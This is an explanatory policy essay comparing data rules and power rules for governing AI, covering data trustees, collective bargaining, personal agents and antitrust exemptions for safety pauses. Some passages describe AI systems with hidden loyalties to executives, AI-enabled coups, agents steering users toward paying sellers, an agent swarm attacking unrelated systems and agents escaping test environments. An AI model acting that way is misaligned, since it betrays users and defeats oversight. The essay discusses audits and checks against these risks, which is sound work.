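When states checked their voter rolls with SAVE, the linked records gave officials names to question, and state law gave them the authority to cancel registrations. Congress could have protected voters by keeping the records apart, by making cancellations harder, or by doing both. Two questions help to show which kind of rule a situation needs:

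1. If the data rule worked perfectly, what could the holder still do?
2. If the power rule worked perfectly, what harm could the data still do?

No real rule works perfectly, but assuming that one does helps to distinguish poor enforcement from a poorly chosen target. Larger fines and more inspectors may stop people from breaking a rule, but they can't fix a rule that addresses the wrong thing.

Apple and Google's Covid-19 system came close to satisfying a perfect data rule, yet Apple could still decide which governments' apps worked properly on an iPhone. In a city with thirty clinics, by contrast, no clinic has much power over patients because they can go elsewhere, but a receptionist who tells an employer about a patient's HIV diagnosis can still do great harm. Both kinds of rule are necessary if serious harm would remain under a data rule alone and also under a power rule alone. If little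 harm would remain under either, legislators can choose the cheaper one.

Whether a check works on data, on power or on both depends on the exact rule. Requiring a search engine to delete its records and requiring it to share them with rivals are both data rules, but they have very different effects. Those effects can also change over time, because a firm that has to share its data may keep its customers in the first year and lose them in the third.

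### What each check acts on

In the table, the first four checks act on data and the other five on power. Portability is a person's ability to take their data to another provider. An independent data trustee is a body that decides who may use people's data and has a duty to act for those people.

| Check | What it acts on | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The uses of data | Data protection authorities and courts | The stated purpose is very broad, or a later law allows new uses |
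| Retention limit | How long the holder keeps data | Data protection authorities and courts | A trained model or a forgotten copy survives the deletion |
| Portability | A person's ability to move their data | Data protection and competition authorities | Few people use it, or the new provider can't read the file |
| Independent data trustee | Who may use the data | The trustee, through contracts and courts | The trustee relies on one customer for its income, or a government orders disclosure |
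| Merger control | Which firms may combine | Competition authorities | Firms form partnerships instead, or one outgrows the rest |
| Interoperability | A platform's ability to shut out rivals | Competition authorities | The platform uses security rules to limit access, or keeps the default position |
| Audit for hidden loyalties | Whom an AI system serves | Independent auditors | The auditors lack access, or their tests miss the loyalty |
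| Access to top models for several bodies | Exclusive control of the best AI | Governments, through laws or contracts | The bodies all answer to one leader or rely on one supplier |
| Several-party approval | One person's ability to order a dangerous use | Technical locks, boards and courts | One person chooses all the approvers |

Authorities can combine the two kinds of check. In December 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, on conditions that last at least ten years. Google had to keep European users' Fitbit health data apart from the data it uses for advertising, and it had to let rival wearable devices keep working with Android phones. The advertising rule alone would not have protected those rivals, since Google could have harmed them without using anyone's health data. Nor would the Android condition have stopped Google from using records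 of people's heart rates to sell advertisements.

A retention limit can fail even when the holder deletes every record on time, because a model trained on those records keeps what it learned from them. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. Regulators would find it much harder to order the deletion of a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users over a few people's records.

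Deletion can also hinder checks on power. If a developer erases the logs of an AI system's work after 30 days, an auditor who begins to suspect in the sixth week that the system has a hidden loyalty has little to examine. One solution is to keep the logs longer but allow their use only in audits.

Several-party approval works only if the approvers are independent. Suppose three people must all agree to a dangerous use of AI, and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If one leader appoints all three and expects obedience, the chance may be close to 10%. Requiring several approvals also causes delays and mistaken refusals. If each person independently has a 95% chance of approving a proper request, all three will approve it only about 86% of the time.

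The effect of an approval requirement depends on where in the chain of command it applies. American rules require at least two people to carry out a nuclear launch, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order one.

### Bargaining collectively over data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes using control over data to limit the power of AI companies. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would pool the rights to their information in organisations that negotiate with these companies. The organisations could bargain over payment, permitted uses and what the companies must report, and would try to block companies from training on members' work without a deal.

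The proposal starts from a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, patents, secrecy and public funding have helped to keep people producing it. AI makes the problem worse because a model can extract what is useful from a text without reproducing the wording that copyright protects.

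If everyone can use the same public information, those with the most capital can profit from it most. The proposal calls the extreme outcome a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold the wealth, information and market power. By this argument, publishing more data does not necessarily spread power. An alternative to both secrecy and full publication is a trusted intermediary that can release information gradually and attach conditions.

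The logarithmic curve that Allcott and colleagues found in search helps to show why producers would have to act together. Suppose the quality of an AI model follows a curve of the same shape, and 1,000 publishers each supply an equal share of its data. If one publisher withdraws, quality falls by

b × ln(1,000/999) ≈ 0.001b

which the company would hardly notice. If 900 withdraw together, it falls by

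b × ln(10) ≈ 2.3b

or about two and a half times the sum of 900 separate withdrawals. One publisher therefore has almost no bargaining power, while a large coalition may have a lot.

The coalition may also be illegal, because competitors who agree on a price, or agree not to sell to a buyer, risk breaking antitrust law. The proposal therefore calls for a safe harbour from the FTC and the Justice Department, a rule that guarantees that specified conduct is legal. It concedes that producers could in an extreme case form a "labor cartel".

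A successful coalition would itself concentrate control over data access, so its members would need to be able to replace its leaders or leave with their own work. Under the proposal, intermediaries could also offer some data free to everyone except the market leaders, which would help small developers more than a licence that only a large company can afford.

### Synthetic data and the falling need for human work

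A coalition can't charge more for its data than a substitute would cost. If an AI company values the data at $50 million a year but can generate an equally good substitute for $10 million, it has no reason to pay more than $10 million. A coalition also can't take back what models have already learned from its members. Its bargaining power is likely to fall fastest in subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a model can practise on problems with checkable answers.

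Other information is hard to replace. A model can't work out how a town council voted last night or how patients responded to a new drug unless somebody records it. So reporters and hospitals have something to sell as long as AI companies need new facts. But facts spread quickly once someone publishes them, and copyright generally doesn't protect them, so a newspaper's advantage may last only an hour.

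Unpublished information is also useful for testing AI. According to the proposal, auditors need material that a model was not trained on, because otherwise it may have learned the answers. A coalition of doctors could keep a set of difficult cases secret and let auditors test medical systems on them. These cases would still be useful even if developers no longer needed human data for training, though a developer might refuse the test unless the law or its customers required it.

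The falling need for human work is a more serious problem. According to the proposal itself, AI will reduce the economic value of many human tasks, including finding complex insights in public information. If AI systems eventually run the experiments and report the news too, workers in general will find it harder to resist by striking, and data producers will lose most of their bargaining power at the time when a few people have the most power.

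Collective bargaining therefore looks most useful as a temporary counterweight. A coalition that negotiates only an annual fee will lose that fee when the company no longer needs its data. While the coalition still has bargaining power, it could ask for longer-lasting terms, such as shares in the company, a seat on its board or a permanent right to audit its models. Even these would leave the company in control of its chips and most of its decisions, so collective bargaining couldn't replace direct checks on power.

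### A pooled health dataset under an independent trustee

The proposal also recommends trusted intermediaries for new kinds of data, including detailed genetic and health records. For example, 40 hospitals could place the records of five million patients with an independent trustee. Researchers would be allowed to analyse the records on the trustee's computers for approved projects, but not to copy them.

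Even if these data rules worked perfectly and the trustee could not use the records to deny anyone treatment or a job, it could still decide whose research goes ahead. If it allowed only one company to train a diagnostic model on the records, that company might become the only good supplier and charge high prices to the hospitals that provided the data. A ban on exclusive licences, published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would remove much of this power.

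The records could still do a lot of harm, because an insurer or a violent former partner may need only one patient's file. Even totals can reveal private facts. Suppose a researcher asks how many of a clinic's 200 employees have HIV, and the answer is four. The researcher then asks the same question about everyone except the one employee born on 3 May 1971, and the answer is three. Together, the two answers reveal that this employee has HIV. The trustee can refuse questions that differ by only a few people, or add small random errors to its answers.

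Most of the protection in this case has to come from rules about data. The trustee's independence matters because someone has to enforce those rules against hospitals and companies that would benefit from breaking them. A trustee that gets 80% of its income from one drug company may be reluctant to refuse its requests.

The arrangement also has to work if the trustee runs out of money. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it had data on about 15 million customers. A non-profit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought most of the business for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policies. Customers could ask the company to delete their data but could not choose the buyer. A health trustee's founding documents should specify who will receive the records if it closes, or require their deletion. These terms could not protect the records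 from a new law compelling disclosure, as the wartime use of census data showed.

### A personal agent that remembers its user and acts for them

Data and power are harder to separate in a personal AI agent, which stores information about its user and can also shop, book travel and send messages. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released such agents for consumers since mid-2026. He also presents the argument of a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, where Radsch works. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warns that one or a few companies could come to control most of what people buy, read and do online.

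The largest companies start with an advantage because they can connect an agent to products that people already use. Colville counts 29 Google products around Gemini and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. These products include email, calendars, maps and operating systems, which can give an agent both information about the user and ways to act on it.

Suppose a perfect data rule lets the company use an agent's memory only for tasks the user requests, and lets the user delete or move it. The company could still demand a commission from every hotel that wants bookings from its agent. If a hotel needs €100 for a room and the commission is 20%, it has to charge €125. The company needs no information about the traveller to do this, only control over enough travellers' bookings that hotels can't afford to refuse. It could also recommend its own services or choose which news people see.

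Portability would reduce some of this power by making it easier to leave, but an agent's memory may contain records of past tasks and conclusions about what the user likes, as well as what the user has told it. The GDPR gives people the right to move data they have provided. European regulators interpret this to include records of users' behaviour, but not a company's inferences. A new agent might therefore learn that someone took 14 train trips, but not the old agent's conclusion that they will pay extra to avoid changing trains.

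Portability also needs interoperability, because someone who moves years of memories to a new agent will soon go back if the new agent can't do the same work. The EU's Android decision addresses the part of interoperability that Google controls.

Suppose the power rule works perfectly, so that a dozen agents compete on equal terms and people can switch in a minute. Colville argues that competition lowers the risk because users can leave a company that treats them badly. This should work well against commissions that raise prices noticeably, but less well against secret use of the agent's memory. An agent's maker could tell an airline that a customer must travel by Friday, as in the funeral example, and the customer would see only a high fare. Someone who tried three agents might also leave sensitive records with three companies.

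A personal agent therefore needs both kinds of check. Purpose limitation and deletion would protect the personal data it holds, while interoperability and merger control would make it easier to replace. A legal duty to act in the user's interest, like the one some financial advisers have, could also bar the agent from steering people towards its maker's partners. Auditors could test for this by giving the agent the same shopping task many times, with price and quality equal across sellers, and changing only which seller pays a commission. If the agent chose a seller more often when that seller paid, it would not be acting only in the user's interest.

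### A frontier developer with little personal data

A developer might train its models on public text and practice problems, sell them to businesses and delete its customers' records. Even a perfect limit on personal data would leave this developer with almost all of its power. It could still keep its best model for itself, decide who may use the others and train them to favour its leaders. A perfect limit on power would prevent all this and remove most of the danger, though the data could still do some harm, since a model may have memorised details about real people. This developer therefore needs checks on power above all.

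Some remedies apply inside the company. 80,000 Hours considers alignment audits and internal information security especially promising against AI-enabled power grabs. An alignment audit examines whether a system pursues the goals its developer has declared. Auditors might ask the system to help hide a fraud that benefits the chief executive, then repeat the request with a stranger as the beneficiary. If it helped only the chief executive, that would be evidence of a hidden loyalty.

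Behavioural tests can easily miss a loyalty that appears only in rare situations. If one request in a million triggers it, the chance that 10,000 random requests will reveal it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

so the auditors also need to inspect the training data, the instructions and the records of who changed them. Internal security helps by preventing anyone from changing these without leaving a record. Most security systems protect a company from outsiders and junior staff, but here the chief executive is also a possible suspect.

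A military AI system could be openly loyal to a head of state, which 80,000 Hours calls a flawed command structure. Audits for hidden loyalties can't prevent this, because the system would be following its official instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

It also recommends giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems. A legislature could then use a model as capable as the government's to examine a budget or look for hidden loyalties. But Marciniak points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If the courts, the legislature and the army each use a different model but all three models run on one company's servers, that company can cut off all three.

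Someone outside the company has to check that the safeguards are still in use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with about the same continuing access as employees. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by November the company had begun working with some, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

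A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away or restrict what they publish. 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A law could stop a chief executive from doing this, but it would be less useful against a government that controlled both the regulator and the AI. Courts and legislatures would then need their own technical staff and access to models.

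### What it costs to disperse power

More developers with powerful AI means more chances for one of them to make a catastrophic mistake. If each of n developers has a probability p of releasing a dangerous system in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, the chance is 14% for three developers and 40% for ten. If audits reduced p to 1%, the chance for ten developers would fall to a little under 10%. Dispersing power therefore makes common safety standards more important, but also means more companies have to agree to them. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

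This problem became a public dispute in 2026. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

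Amodei then called for a slower pace in September. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

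The legal difficulty comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to delay better products, their customers lose a benefit of competition. Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

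Companies also have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines at the end of its term, and the antitrust agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance only in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A company can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but they often take months to answer, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Just Security also argues that fear of antitrust law has already discouraged American developers from responding together to distillation campaigns. Companies share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

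### The proposed exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about serious AI security risks and for agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce them. The risks include weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI and theft of models by hostile countries.

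Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing before an agreed delay, but would not need approval. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. A company that received information from a rival would have to use it for security and have controls that limit other uses, a form of purpose limitation.

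The bill would keep the notices secret and sets no end date for an agreed delay, so an emergency measure could become a lasting arrangement between the largest companies. Customers could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but they might never learn that an agreement existed. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

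Supporters of legal protection argue that uncertainty alone can discourage useful cooperation. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, suggests Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. It adds the agencies could help without a new law by confirming that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against its harm to competition.

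Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI companies fear that the companies would use safety to protect their position. In Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Trump administration later described the request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

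Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could preserve the leader's position, but it could also stop the leader from using automated research to pull further ahead. Its effect on the concentration of power therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

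On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that certain safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said that cooperation with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier. The consumers treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

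Public statements that several companies favour a slower pace do not by themselves prove an agreement, and companies can work together on safety without promising to delay anything. But the lawsuit could discourage cooperation, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their damages. An American waiver would not protect the companies abroad, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says that in Europe they have nobody to ask for one.

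Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One said that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and published a selection of anonymous answers, so the report is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

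The case for protecting the exchange of safety information is much stronger than the case for letting companies agree on a slowdown. If one developer warns another that its agents have learned to escape a test environment, customers lose nothing. In an agreed slowdown, a few companies would make a decision that affects everyone and that smaller rivals and the public could not easily challenge. However, the public also can't opt out of the consequences of a reckless race.

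Congress could reduce this conflict by setting the limits itself, so that companies would not need private agreements with their rivals. Amodei's November proposals call for legislation on testing, embedded evaluators and the speed at which AI may improve itself. Congress could also make the limits public, give them an end date and let smaller developers challenge them in court. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small firms, but Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry would remain because the rules would add to the cost of catching up with the leaders.
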